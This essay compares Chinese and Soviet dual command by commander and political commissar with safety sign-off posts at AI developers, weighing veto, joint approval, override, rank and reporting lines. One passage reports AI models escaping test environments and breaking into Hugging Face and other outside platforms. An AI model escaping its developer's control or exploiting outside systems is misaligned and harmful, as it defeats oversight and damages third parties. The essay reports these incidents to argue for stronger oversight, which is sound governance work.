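# Military dual command with a political officer as a model for safety sign-off at AI developers

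## Two officers, one decision: the comparison and its terms

Dual command is an arrangement in which two officers, one military and one political, jointly lead the same unit. In China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), a unit's commander shares leadership with a political officer of equal standing who represents the Chinese Communist Party. Some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have set up something superficially similar. Alongside a chief executive who wants to release new models, they have a person or committee with a say over whether a model is safe enough to release. Fortune (2025) reported that at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a four-person panel led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter can halt a release. In both settings, an organisation whose main task is to act fast has given a second person or group the power to say no. What does the organisation gain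 and lose by doing so?

Nobody appears to have published this comparison in full. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026), by a major in the Singapore Army, comes closest. It asks whether Western armed forces could use such a post, but does not discuss AI. The facts about armies and companies therefore have named sources, while the parallels between them are inference. These parallels concern how a post is designed: what its holder may stop, how senior the holder is, and who can dismiss him or her. They imply nothing about the aims of the Communist Party or of any AI company, and a reader who rejects the party's aims for its army can still ask whether the political officer does the job effectively.

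### Why a party put a second officer beside the first

A political commissar is the political officer of a PLA unit at regiment level or above. Battalions and companies also have political officers, with lower-ranking titles. *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013) lists commissars' duties as carrying out the decisions of the unit's party committee (the party body that settles major questions), enforcing discipline among party members, and teaching the troops politics. Lim adds morale, welfare and administration, much of which sergeants handle in Western armies. Commissars are uniformed officers, and many began on the command track, but their purpose is political. The PLA is the armed wing of the party, not a national army, and political work exists to keep it that way. Allen and colleagues date the first Chinese commissars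 to 1929, while other accounts date them to 1927.

The Bolsheviks had used the post a decade earlier, for a clearer reason. In 1918 they were building the Red Army during a civil war, and many of the people who knew how to command an army had served the tsar. The new government needed their skill but did not trust their loyalty.

*Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (Trotsky, 1918), a decree of 6 April, sets out the remedy. A commissar saw the same reports as the commander and countersigned his orders, and the orders of a Military Council had no force unless at least one commissar had signed them. By signing, the commissar vouched that an order had a military reason rather than a counter-revolutionary one, but not that it was a good order. The commander alone was responsible for success or failure in battle. A commissar who thought a plan was poor could report his dissatisfaction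 to the council above, but he could countermand an operational order only if he had grounds to believe that its motive was counter-revolutionary.

The party created the post of commissar because it needed expert commanders, had few people able to judge their work, and feared what they might do with their troops. Trotsky's commissars guarded against betrayal and left the commander responsible for avoiding mistakes. At an AI company the worry is mostly about mistakes. A chief executive may be loyal to the company and still be wrong about what a model will do, so whoever checks that judgement has to examine technical questions, which Trotsky told his commissars to leave alone.

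### What a company decides when it releases a model

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the largest general-purpose models. California defined the term in law in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

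Release means making a model available outside the company, whether through a chat window or as a downloadable file. The act's term is "deploy", which excludes lending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. Internal deployment means use inside the company, as when a developer's engineers have a new model write code before any customer has seen it.

Companies check risk before release because a release is hard to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's files, it cannot recall the copies others have made. Under California's SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level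 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

Escape was a fairly abstract item when the act passed, but it has since happened. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that the company then asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A check that applies only at release does nothing about a model that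 causes harm during testing, so a serious question about any such post is whether the second officer's power also covers internal deployment.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, the policy that sets out which risks it tests for and who decides what follows. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards, both when it decides to deploy a model and when it decides to use one extensively within the company. The act does not name a person who must be satisfied before the model is released. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California law also sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and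 disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies verify what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

Governor Gavin Newsom has compared leaving regulation to the companies to letting the fox guard the henhouse. His administration's November 2026 recommendations include state baseline standards and a power to order an emergency shutdown, but they are not yet law. For now, the person who can refuse a release in California will usually be someone chosen by the company or by a body tied to it.

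### A model is ready on Friday

Suppose a developer finishes a model on Friday and the chief executive wants to release it on Monday. The safety officer (here, anyone at a developer whose approval or advice on risk is part of the release decision, whatever their title) objects. She has read the test results and thinks the model gives hackers far too much help breaking into computer networks. What happens next depends on which power she has.

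She may only be able to advise. In that case she writes down her objection, the chief executive reads it, and he may release the model on Monday anyway. Advice will often be weak, but it can have considerable influence where ignoring it has consequences. Lim gives the example of military lawyers in the United States. Their advice limits what commanders can do, which sometimes greatly annoys them, but commanders accept the limits as part of serving under civilian values.

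A veto is the power to block a decision but not to make a different one. If the safety officer vetoes Monday's release on Friday, the release does not happen. She cannot limit the release to a few trusted customers or order the engineers to retrain the model. The chief executive has to come back with a proposal she is willing to let pass.

Under joint approval, a decision needs the consent of two named people or bodies. If the safety officer objects, the model is held back, just as it would be under a veto. The two rules differ when she does nothing. Suppose the test results reach her late on Friday afternoon and she cannot get through them by Monday. With a veto, the model is released because she has not objected, whereas under joint approval it is held until she signs. A company in a hurry can therefore get round a veto by leaving its holder too little time to find the problem. Under joint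 approval it has to press her for a signature, which is at least more visible. Trotsky's countersignature on the orders of a Military Council was joint approval in this sense.

Override is the power of someone else to go ahead despite a veto or a negative recommendation. For example, the safety officer vetoes a model's release on Friday, the board hears both sides on Saturday, and the company releases the model on Monday. The effect of an override depends on who holds it. If the chief executive can override the safety officer himself, her veto is only advice that delays the release. If the power belongs to people who have no launch date to defend, it works more like an appeal to a higher court, and it protects the company against a safety officer who is mistaken.

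One post can combine several of these powers. Both the commander and Trotsky's commissar had to approve an order before it went out. The commissar could veto an order only on the ground that it was counter-revolutionary; on everything else, he could advise and complain to his superiors. An AI developer could divide these powers the same way, giving its safety officer a veto for catastrophic risks and an advisory role on the rest.

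### The argument for a single commander

Most Western officers would object to all of this because it violates unity of command, the principle that one commander holds authority and answers for the result. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) lists unity of command among the nine principles of war and defines it to mean that "a single commander coordinates the actions of all forces toward a common objective." The Army concedes that cooperation may also produce coordination, but it prefers a single commander because it considers this the most effective way to unify effort and believes that spreading responsibility creates misunderstandings under the stress of combat.

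That reason contains two arguments, and they do not apply equally well to AI companies. One is about confusion and delay in a fight. Lim explains that dual command could worsen both because two people take longer to decide than one, equals have no obvious way to settle a disagreement, and subordinates may hear two different intentions and take sides. But he observes that the need for quick decisions arises mainly during active hostilities, and that many other military decisions would benefit from a slower, collective process. Releasing a model looks like one of these slower decisions. A week's delay may lose the company money and its lead over rivals, but the company is not under attack. The argument is stronger when a model is doing damage and somebody has to shut it off within the hour.

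The other argument, which does not depend on speed, is that requiring two signatures lets each signer leave responsibility to the other. Lim describes an officer who goes along with his partner's decision, despite private doubts, to avoid conflict between them. A safety officer and a chief executive who have to work together for years could fall into the same habit, and after an accident each could point to the other's signature. Trotsky divided the blame in advance, making the commander answer for the battle and the commissar for the motive behind the order. An AI developer would find responsibility harder to divide, because judging whether a model is safe overlaps heavily with judging whether it is ready.

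The Army does not always require unity of command, either. Under the manual, commanders who do not control all the organisations in an area, as when working with allies or civilian agencies, should seek unity of effort through coordination. *Unity of Command or Unity of Effort*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, similarly treats unity of command as the main tool for unity of effort but not the only one. If that is right, whether a second officer is a mistake depends on whether the two can still work towards the same goal, and on what the organisation gains in return for the added friction.

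### Three features in one post

A PLA commissar takes part in the unit's major decisions, is the commander's equal, and represents the party, which wants to know what the commander is doing. A single yes or no on whether the commissar is a good model for AI developers would cover all of these features at once, so it would be of little use to anyone designing a safety sign-off role. It helps to consider separately the power to block a decision, the rank of the person who holds that power, and whom that person answers to.

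The three can occur separately in practice. The State Department assigns foreign policy advisers to American commanders. These advisers come from outside the military and may be quite senior, but they have no power to block an operation. Allen and colleagues describe how Taiwan still has political officers, but they no longer have power over the commander. They now attend only the meetings relevant to their work and may not interfere in operations. Lim suggests that the ideal commissar would be one rank below the commander, senior enough to be heard but ultimately subordinate. He also warns against making the political officer so junior that everyone can ignore him. A company could also let any engineer on the test team stop a release, which would give them the power to block without rank.

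Whom the officer answers to is the least visible of the three. A separate line of report lets an officer answer to someone other than the executive whose decisions the officer checks. Trotsky's commissar had such a line to the council above him. In the PLA, the commissar also has influence over the commander, by giving the commander's superior an opinion of the commander's performance. By contrast, a safety officer might hold a full veto over releases while her salary, budget and next job all depend on the chief executive. Her formal powers don't determine whether she will use that veto when it matters.

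The features also affect one another. If a safety officer can veto an executive's decisions, the executive who fills the post has a reason to prefer someone agreeable, or someone who will not look very hard. A sharp and stubborn adviser without a veto might then prevent more harm than a mild officer with one. This is a reason to test each feature separately, by asking what changes when a company adds the power to block but keeps rank and reporting line the same, and then changing rank and reporting line in turn.

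## How a PLA commander and commissar share command

No published rule lets a PLA commissar cancel a commander's plan on his own. He votes on the committee that decides on the plan, usually chairs it, and can help or harm the careers of its other members. Popular accounts often describe him as more powerful than this. His actual power is hard to establish because the PLA keeps some of its rules private and has not fought a large war since 1979.

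### What the regulations provide

The Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, set out the arrangement in *中国人民解放军内务条令（试行）* (2018), a trial edition of the PLA's Interior Service Regulations. Under Article 25, the commander and the commissar of a brigade or regiment are both heads of all its personnel and are jointly responsible for all its work. The commander has the main responsibility for military work, which includes readiness, training and commanding the unit in combat. Article 26 gives the commissar the main responsibility for political work. Battalions and companies have the same pairing, but a platoon leader has no political officer and is fully responsible for the platoon.

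Neither article lets one head cancel the other's orders or covers what a soldier should do if the two disagree. Under Article 38, a subordinate may suggest that an order is mistaken but must carry it out unless his superior changes it. This rule does little to help a soldier whose two superiors give him conflicting orders.

Article 26 refers readers to a separate set of Political Work Regulations for the details of the commissar's job. The party issued a new edition in February 2021, but its full text was still not public when two Taiwanese colonels, 陳 and 莊 (2021), analysed it later that year in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*. The Interior Service Regulations have also been revised, and the revised edition has 311 articles, according to Huanqiu's *新修订的共同条令有14个主要改点*, a Chinese news report. Outsiders studying what a commissar is allowed to stop therefore rely largely on older editions, PLA handbooks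 and the Chinese military press.

*The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army* (Li 2022) draws on a 2015 handbook for party committees from an air force publisher. The handbook's central principle is that the committee leads collectively, while the commander and commissar divide the work of carrying out its decisions. Committee members, who are nominally equal, discuss major issues and settle them by vote. The commander is then responsible for carrying out the military decisions and the commissar for the political ones. The PLA doesn't apply this principle at the very top, where, Li explains, Xi has revived a rule that the chairman of the Central Military Commission decides all important issues himself.

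### One decision aboard a frigate

The Chinese navy is the most useful case because *Party on the Bridge* (2020), by Jeff Benson and Zi Yang, examines commissars aboard its warships and submarines. Benson was a U.S. Navy commander on a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and Yang was a China analyst in Singapore. Suppose a Chinese frigate is shadowing a foreign destroyer in disputed waters, and the frigate's captain wants to cut across the destroyer's bow to make it turn away.

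Article 25 gives the commander the job of proposing military tasks, so the captain would normally raise the idea. He would probably discuss it privately with the commissar before anyone called a meeting. *Political Commissars on Chinese Warships Play Crucial Role in Interactions* (Grady, 2020) quotes Yang as saying at a CSIS event that the officers "first try to sort out matters in a personal manner."

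A major issue then goes to the ship's party committee. The committee has five or six members, including the captain, the senior political officer, a deputy political officer, and executive officers for operations and logistics, according to a blogger's summary of Benson and Yang's findings (Quanticle, 2024). Lim says major issues include military affairs, political work, personnel readiness and logistics, which together cover almost everything. Yang's examples were whether to confront another vessel and whether a submarine should surface.

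Yet Quanticle points out that little public guidance exists on what makes an issue major or what happens if the members disagree about whether to vote. If crossing the destroyer's bow is ordinary ship-handling, the captain can give the order himself, but if it is a major issue, he needs a majority. A commissar who wants to slow him down might therefore do better to argue that the manoeuvre is a major issue than to argue against the manoeuvre itself.

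The commissar normally chairs the meeting as the committee's secretary, with the captain as his deputy. Li notes that the commander sometimes serves as secretary instead because he is more senior. The captain might argue that the destroyer will give way, while the commissar might ask what the party wants from the encounter and how a collision would look abroad. The committee then decides by majority vote. Quanticle writes that the members have usually discussed the matter beforehand, so the vote is a formality.

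If the committee approves, the captain carries out the military part, deciding when to turn, how fast to go and how close to get. The commissar looks after the crew's morale and discipline and any psychological operations. According to a 2025 U.S. Army paper, *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities*, both officers should accept the committee's vote as final.

The same paper describes how a plan moves through an army unit, which has more people to draft it. The staff writes the plan and the party committee reviews it. The political officer then approves it for the party, and the commander signs last, giving final approval.

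The frigate must report to its superiors afterwards. The Interior Service Regulations require units to report every day, to report accidents and special situations immediately, and to give updates on important tasks. A unit must also refer upward any problem it has no authority to decide or cannot resolve, so a divided committee can refer its dispute to its superiors if it has time to wait for an answer.

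Quanticle warns that a foreign ship's captain may think he has settled a matter with his Chinese counterpart, only for the party committee to override the agreement. The Chinese captain then looks indecisive or dishonest, when he never had the authority to make the promise alone.

### When the commander may decide alone

A captain can't convene a committee meeting during a missile attack. The handbook that Li cites gives the commander "authority to command according to circumstances" in crises and war, without consulting the committee first. He must report at a later meeting how he used that authority and what he accomplished. The U.S. Army paper extends this exception to the political officer, but its source for this is a Chinese military encyclopedia from the 1990s. Li's version, which names only the commander, uses a more recent source and is probably more reliable.

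What counts as an emergency is unclear. An incoming missile surely qualifies, and a destroyer on course to hit the frigate within two minutes probably does too. Now suppose the destroyer's position gives the captain a twenty-minute opening he wants to use. There is time for a quick meeting with the commissar, but perhaps not to resolve a disagreement. The captain has to judge for himself whether he may skip the meeting, and the commissar will be among those who later review that judgement. Yang told the CSIS event that the commissar would evaluate the commander's decisions even after an emergency.

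Expecting a review of this kind can affect the captain's decision. Quanticle, in a comment below the online review, doubts that many captains would declare an emergency to take a chance shot if their own ship were not in immediate danger. This is a guess, but the incentive is real, because a captain who acts alone has to defend himself to the committee, while one who waits for it shares the blame for a missed opportunity.

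The PLA's Article 38 sets a tighter rule for a related problem. A subordinate may depart from an order if the situation has changed sharply, the order truly cannot be carried out, and he has no time or no means to ask for instructions. He must follow his superior's overall intent and report promptly afterwards. The rule doesn't govern a captain's relations with his committee, but a similar test would make it much clearer when he could act without the committee. Lim also considers the emergency exception too ambiguous, but finds it logical to switch from joint to single command when there is no time for joint command.

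In an emergency, a captain can act without the second officer's consent. An AI developer might borrow that idea, but it would probably need to reverse the roles. A developer's most likely emergency is a model that is already doing harm, and the urgent action is to switch it off. The safety officer would therefore need the authority to do that alone, and could explain the decision to the chief executive afterwards.

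### Morale, personnel and the commander's record

Much of a commissar's work is managing and supporting personnel, not blocking the commander. The U.S. Army paper describes political officers who manage personnel files, approve promotions, punish misconduct, settle grievances and arrange mental health support. Li adds that in regiments and larger units, the commissar has a political work department with specialists in personnel, political education, public relations and discipline inspection. Political officers in battalions and companies have no such staff. A brigade commissar can therefore learn what is happening in the unit from his own staff, without relying on what the commander chooses to share.

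Accounts differ on how much the political officer contributes to the commander's assessment. According to Lim, he gives the commander's superior an opinion, but this is not a formal evaluation. The U.S. Army paper, citing a Chinese guide from 2003, says he provides no specific input into the evaluation, although he does report on the commander's loyalty and adherence to party policy. Quanticle considers his influence greater than Lim or the Army paper does. The navy has no central promotion board, so committees in higher units decide who advances, based partly on the political officer's observations.

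Despite their differences, these accounts all describe the commissar passing upward information that could damage the commander's career, and none describes a formal power to grade him. Promotion in the army depends on loyalty to the party, so a bad report on loyalty could do as much harm as a bad report on seamanship. This gives the commander a reason to keep the commissar content even when he has the votes to ignore him.

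### Can the commissar overrule any order?

StrategyPage's *China Cripples Naval Officers* (2020), a popular article on Chinese naval leadership, makes the strongest version of a common claim, that the commissar "can overrule the ship commander at any time and in any situation." The article cites no regulation for this. But it also calls the commissar the captain's equal and says political officers usually look after morale and special events.

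The claim that the political officer can overrule any order does not fit the procedure. An officer with that power would not need to win a vote, and the captain's emergency authority would be worthless if the political officer could cancel it. The joint responsibilities in Articles 25 and 26 also do not rank either officer above the other.

Some evidence suggests that the commissar has more than a vote, though. Li writes that the commissar's equal grade gives him the power to co-sign orders with the commander. Trotsky's rule of countersignature went further. Li does not claim that a PLA order fails if the commissar refuses to sign, so the commissar may not be able to block it.

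The U.S. Army paper comes closer to describing joint approval. It says major decisions require consensus between the two officers and separate approval by the political officer. But it also treats the committee's vote as final, and it does not explain how these rules fit together. For example, if the committee approves a plan four to one over the commissar's objection, the vote would let the plan proceed, but his lack of approval would block it. The most plausible reading is that the two officers are expected to agree, and that the committee decides if they don't.

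On that reading, the commissar can block the captain's manoeuvre only by winning three of the committee's five votes. He has his own and can probably count on his deputy's, so he must persuade one of the two executive officers, both of whom work for the captain. If he can't, he may still delay the decision as chair or complain to his superiors, but the manoeuvre will go ahead. A safety officer in the same position would have one vote on a release committee that included the chief executive's own subordinates, and could not hold back a model alone.

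### Mission commanders and the *Yingtan*

StrategyPage traces part of the commissar's supposed supremacy to 2018, when naval commissars gained the title of "mission commander". Lim confirms the change, dates it to mid-2018, and notes that the navy had previously reserved the title for military commanders. Naval commissars must also study naval operations and pass exams in them.

*Blue Water Command* (Martinson, 2023) describes how the Chinese navy, as it began to sail further from home, put senior officers aboard its ships to supervise the captains on important missions. These mission commanders had ultimate authority, and a captain could do nothing without the mission commander's consent. The mission commander was usually a more experienced sailor, often a former captain, and was not the party's representative.

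Early in 2018, the navy's party committee barred headquarters from placing mission commanders on individual ships. Martinson concludes that this put captains back in charge, at least on paper. A few months later, commissars received the title of mission commander. Lim calls the title mission-specific, which suggests that a commissar may lead a particular mission without becoming the captain's permanent superior. StrategyPage infers that commissars became ultimately responsible for a ship's goals, but it would be odd for the navy to remove one supervisor so that captains could run their own ships and then install another with the same powers.

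The best-known case of a commissar in command occurred in March 1988, when Chinese and Vietnamese forces clashed at Johnson South Reef in the South China Sea. The captain of the frigate *Yingtan* had fallen ill, so its commissar took his place and directed the ship's operations. This was thirty years before the 2018 change, although StrategyPage presents the commissar's role as the captain's replacement as part of that change.

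The case shows that the PLA treats the commissar as a possible replacement for the commander. It is not evidence about commissars overruling commanders, because no captain was on duty. According to the U.S. Army paper, command would probably pass to either the commissar or the deputy commander, depending on their personalities and experience. Few AI developers would want their safety officer to run the company while the chief executive was ill, so they have less reason to look for someone who could do both jobs.

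### Who gets his way

The political scientist You Ji argued in 2007 that commissars only appear to be the commanders' equals. According to Lim's summary, he argued that the commander and his subordinates outnumber the political officers on the committee, and that the drive to build a modern fighting force has raised the standing of the military side. Two lists of committee members seem to support the first point. Of the five posts that Quanticle lists for a ship's committee, three are military and two are political. *People's Liberation Navy*, an undated reference page from GlobalSecurity, lists more members for regiments and above: the commander, the commissar, their deputies, and the heads of the headquarters, political, logistics and equipment departments. If each side has one deputy, that makes five military officers and three political ones.

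These ratios are not fixed. In an official question-and-answer session on the PLA's 2020 party-building rules, which CSIS published in translation, military officials said that committees would now follow general principles of composition instead of set numbers, because units at the same level had become too different for one formula. You's figures may therefore hold in some units but not in others.

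His argument also assumes that the military members vote together. But a logistics officer who hopes for promotion needs the commander's recommendation and, according to the U.S. Army paper, the approval of the political officer and the party committee, so he has good reasons to avoid offending either the commander or the political officer. This may help explain why the vote is so often a formality, since members in his position would much rather the two leaders agree beforehand than have to choose between them.

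Li gives a different reason to think that commissars seldom resist their commanders. They come from within the PLA and depend on it for their grades, ranks and pay. They improve their prospects by cooperating with their commanders, reporting good results and covering up failures. If he is right, a commissar might not resist even when he has the votes to win.

Yang, by contrast, told the CSIS event that Xi "has tipped the balance a little more to the commissar", partly by making sure commissars understand the operations of the ships and squadrons they serve in. A commissar who has passed the examinations can question a captain's plan on operational grounds. But the same training also makes the two professions more alike. Lim cites a 2021 analysis of the air force's past commissars, which found that five had held senior commands before taking the post and three later commanded the air force.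 Commissars with careers like these know the commander's work well, but they may also be inclined to see things as he does.

In *Operation Red Sea* (2018), a film the Chinese navy helped to produce, a captain who has lost contact with a group of marines ashore must choose between waiting for them and moving his ship, with evacuated civilians aboard, out of danger. The commissar takes him aside and, without a vote or an order, persuades him to move the ship by reminding him of the political importance of the civilians' safety. Lim reads the scene as the PLA's ideal, in which the commissar advises tactfully and the commander remains responsible. The film is evidence of how the navy would like the partnership to look.

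Nobody outside the PLA appears to have a record of how these committees vote, and Lim considers the evidence for You's view uncertain. The balance has also changed over time, and in some periods the commissar stood above the commander. Today the captain probably prevails on how to fight the ship, while the commissar probably has the most influence over personnel and politics. It is harder to tell who would prevail when a decision is both military and political, such as whether to make a close pass in front of a foreign destroyer.

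### The standard criticisms and Lim's replies

Lim answers each of the usual objections to dual command. He argues that it adds less delay than it seems to, because Western commanders already consult their staff, executive officers and senior enlisted advisers before most important decisions. The emergency exception applies when there is no time to consult.

Martinson found that many in the Chinese navy thought the use of mission commanders made ships less agile, because captains needed approval for every important decision. These complaints were about peacetime missions, and how much worse the problem would be in a war is unknown. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023) points out that only a real test would show how restrictive collective leadership is.

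A second officer can also save a ship. In 2014 a Chinese submarine met an underwater wave and almost sank to a depth where the pressure would have crushed it. Martinson credits the submarine's survival to the quick thinking of the mission commander aboard, who commanded the whole submarine flotilla. He was able to help because he had experience and the authority to act, and a less expert officer who could only object would have been of no use. This is an argument for AI developers to choose a safety officer who understands the models at least as well as the people who want to release them.

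To prevent deadlock, Lim would have the two officers agree in advance on how to settle disputes. He also values disagreement because it can expose one person's mistake. The PLA already settles disputes by committee vote and can refer problems to a higher level. Neither method helps much when a ship has lost contact with its headquarters, and a committee of six could split three to three. Quanticle adds that nobody knows how the committees would work in wartime.

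Lim's answer to the problem of conflicting orders is to put decisions in writing. He also correctly points out that subordinates misunderstand orders under a single commander too. But a sailor on an American ship can take a conflict up the chain to the captain, who settles it, whereas only the committee can settle a conflict between the captain and the commissar on a Chinese ship. Written decisions work better for plans than for orders shouted across a bridge. They would suit a model release fairly well, since a company can write down exactly what it has approved and has days to do so.

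Lim's answer is weakest on blurred responsibility. He compares the commander and commissar to a father and mother, and argues that two parents are probably better for a child than one, even with a greater risk of infighting and diffused responsibility. He therefore accepts the objection but claims that the benefits outweigh it. This does not help an investigator assign responsibility if the frigate hits the destroyer. The captain is mainly responsible for military work, the commissar is jointly responsible for everything, and a majority of the committee voted for the manoeuvre, so each of them can truthfully say that the decision was not his alone.

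Another criticism is that a commander who knows his commissar is reporting on him may put his own career before his unit, and that his subordinates may stop trying anything new. Lim replies that armed forces have always served political ends, so an officer who keeps a commander in line with those ends should help. That may justify watching the commander, but he still has a reason to avoid risks. Engineers at an AI company could become similarly cautious if they learned that whatever they told the safety officer in confidence might appear in their performance reviews.

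## When the political officer stands above the commander

Today's PLA commissar is at most the commander's equal on paper. Some earlier commissars, in China and in the Soviet army whose system China adapted, had much more power and could stop a commander's order, arrest him, or direct a campaign themselves. A board that was very worried about AI risk might want a similar arrangement, in which a safety officer could overrule the chief executive. The Soviet Union is the natural place to look for evidence of how this works, because it changed the commissar's standing five times between 1925 and 1942.

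### Countersigned orders and the return to one commander

Under Trotsky's 1918 decree, a commissar vouched for an order by signing it. Once he signed, the order had the force of law and he had to make sure the troops obeyed it to the letter. If he knowingly tolerated disobedience, he faced immediate dismissal and prosecution.

The rule that the commissar could veto only counter-revolutionary orders was probably a weak limit in practice. According to *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981), a study by a U.S. Army major, commissars could even arrest commanders for actions they considered counter-revolutionary. The commissar decided for himself what counted, and few former tsarist officers would have wanted to challenge him. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine adds that commissars usually lacked military competence and that professional officers resented their interference.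 A narrow veto can become a broad one if its holder decides when it applies. An AI developer that limits its safety officer's veto to catastrophic risks would therefore need someone else to settle disputes about which risks are catastrophic.

Mikhail Frunze, who succeeded Trotsky as head of the army, introduced single command in 1925 (the Encyclopedia of Ukraine dates the change to 1924). By then, Connolly writes, well over three-quarters of corps commanders and almost half of the commanders of divisions, regiments and companies belonged to the party, so the government had less reason to fear them. It made the change one unit at a time, depending on whether it trusted the commander, and finished by 1931. The commander's new political assistant countersigned only orders on party matters. Even then, a company's political instructor remained independent of the company commander on political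 questions.

This was a sensible way to retire a check, because the post lost its powers only where trust had grown. An AI developer would find the method harder to copy, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't. A chief executive's good record with earlier models is therefore weaker evidence about how they will handle the next one.

### Four reversals between 1937 and 1942

The party restored commissars in 1937, while Stalin was purging the officer corps, and the Encyclopedia of Ukraine connects the two. Allen and colleagues date the requirement for political officers in every regiment and larger unit to May, and a formal statute followed on 15 August. The party's immediate worry was its own army; Germany would not attack for another four years.

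Connolly writes that these commissars were formally the commanders' equals but had more power in practice. The commissars looked for officers who lacked enthusiasm for the party, and most commanders feared and distrusted them. The purge then reached the commissars too. Allen and colleagues report that some historians trace the political officers' bad reputation to this period, when soldiers thought they lacked courage or cared too much about procedure. A commander who could lose his life on a commissar's word had good reason to be cautious, but none of these accounts measures the effect on fighting.

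On 12 August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which issued decrees for the Soviet parliament, ended the arrangement. Its decree is reproduced as *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, an online archive of Soviet documents. The Presidium declared that commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks and that commanders had become much stronger in recent years. It made the commander responsible for political work as well and gave him a political deputy. It did not mention the war with Finland, which had ended five months earlier and in which the Red Army had suffered enormous losses against a much smaller opponent. That war is a likelier reason for the change than the growing strength of an officer corps that Stalin had recently purged.

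Single command lasted eleven months. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and the Presidium brought the commissars back on 16 July. Its order, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), gave them a much larger job than Trotsky had given them. A commissar now carried full responsibility, equally with the commander, for "the fulfillment of all military tasks." He had to help the commander and build up his authority, while keeping rigid control over whether the unit carried out the high command's orders. The Presidium justified the change by saying that the war had widened political work and made commanders' jobs harder. Connolly gives the less flattering explanation that German forces were overwhelming the Red Army and people in Ukraine were welcoming the Germans as liberators.

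The Presidium abolished commissars for the last time on 9 October 1942. According to the text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the system had grown out of distrust for commanders, who had now proved themselves in battle. The Presidium reasoned that keeping the system could slow improvements in how the army ran its troops, and that it put commissars in "a false position." Political officers became the commander's deputies, and the army was to move more of the militarily capable ones into command posts. The praise for commanders deserves some scepticism, because the Presidium had said much the same in 1940, less than a year before it put commissars back beside them.

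The party went on watching its commanders after 1942. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966) describes overlapping and rival authorities that kept officers unsure of their own status. Fifteen years later, Connolly thought the political deputy no longer seriously obstructed a commander's decisions, although he still helped decide the commander's evaluation and assignment. He concluded that the two depended on each other. He may have been too optimistic, because some of his evidence came from stories in the army's newspaper, where disputes between the two tended to end happily. Still, under the arrangement that the Soviet Union kept longest, from 1942 until its collapse, the political officer could no longer block orders but could still report to the party.

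### The Chinese commissar's early powers

According to *China's Political Commissars and Commanders* (Kondapalli, 2005), the Chinese Communist Party traces its commissars to a decision at its Sixth Congress in 1928. The party's Red Army had a Soviet model to copy. The army's draft regulations of 1930 reportedly let a commissar suspend a commander's order when the two disagreed, and report the dispute to the level above. If so, he had wider power than Trotsky's commissar, because he could use it without suspecting treason.

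The two parties also came to the post from different positions. In *中共中央控制紅軍的歷程*, Ren Wei (2017) describes how the Chinese Red Army grew in remote areas with almost no money or staff from the party's leaders in Shanghai. Those leaders tried to tighten their hold on the army only around 1930, when it was already large and succeeding. In *The Revolutionary Origin of the CCP Commissar System*, Zhou (2023) finds that Chinese commissars did more than Soviet ones to break down the distinction between the revolution and the military. That makes it less surprising that some of them directed campaigns.

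Formal equality between commander and commissar came later, probably in the 1950s. According to *Article 21*, a reference page on the new state's founding charter from The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954, the Korean War weakened the practice of commissars countersigning orders. Mao also wanted a change. Kondapalli quotes him telling the Military Academy's first graduates in July 1952 that the army had emphasised political work, neglected staff work, and sometimes filled command staffs with weaker people.

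By 2003, the Central Military Commission's political work regulations put the commissar and the commander on the equal footing they have today. Some countersigning remained, as a party handbook from 2001 still had the commissar help draw up combat plans and sign the resulting orders.

Formal equality between commanders and commissars did not end complaints about domination. In the 1980s, PLA writers objected that collective leadership could turn into one man making the decisions, and that some commissars had placed themselves above their committees. Li Dexin wrote in 1989 that under dual leadership, the people responsible for decisions were not the ones who made them. Political shocks could also shift the balance. After the killings around Tiananmen Square that year, Kondapalli notes, the army's political chief, Yang Baibing, tried to give commissars the predominant role. The party changed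 course after its Fourteenth Congress.

### First commissars, and Liu and Deng

Before 2016, PLA reserve units had a "first commissar", a local party secretary who ranked above both the commander and the ordinary commissar, according to 2022 testimony by Roderick Lee, an analyst of the Chinese military. Before the Cultural Revolution, senior provincial party secretaries held posts with the same title in military regions and districts, which let civilian officials supervise the forces stationed there.

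A first commissar's main job was to run the party in his area. He outranked both officers but presumably left the daily work to them, so he was more like the chair of a company's board than a safety officer who reads the test results.

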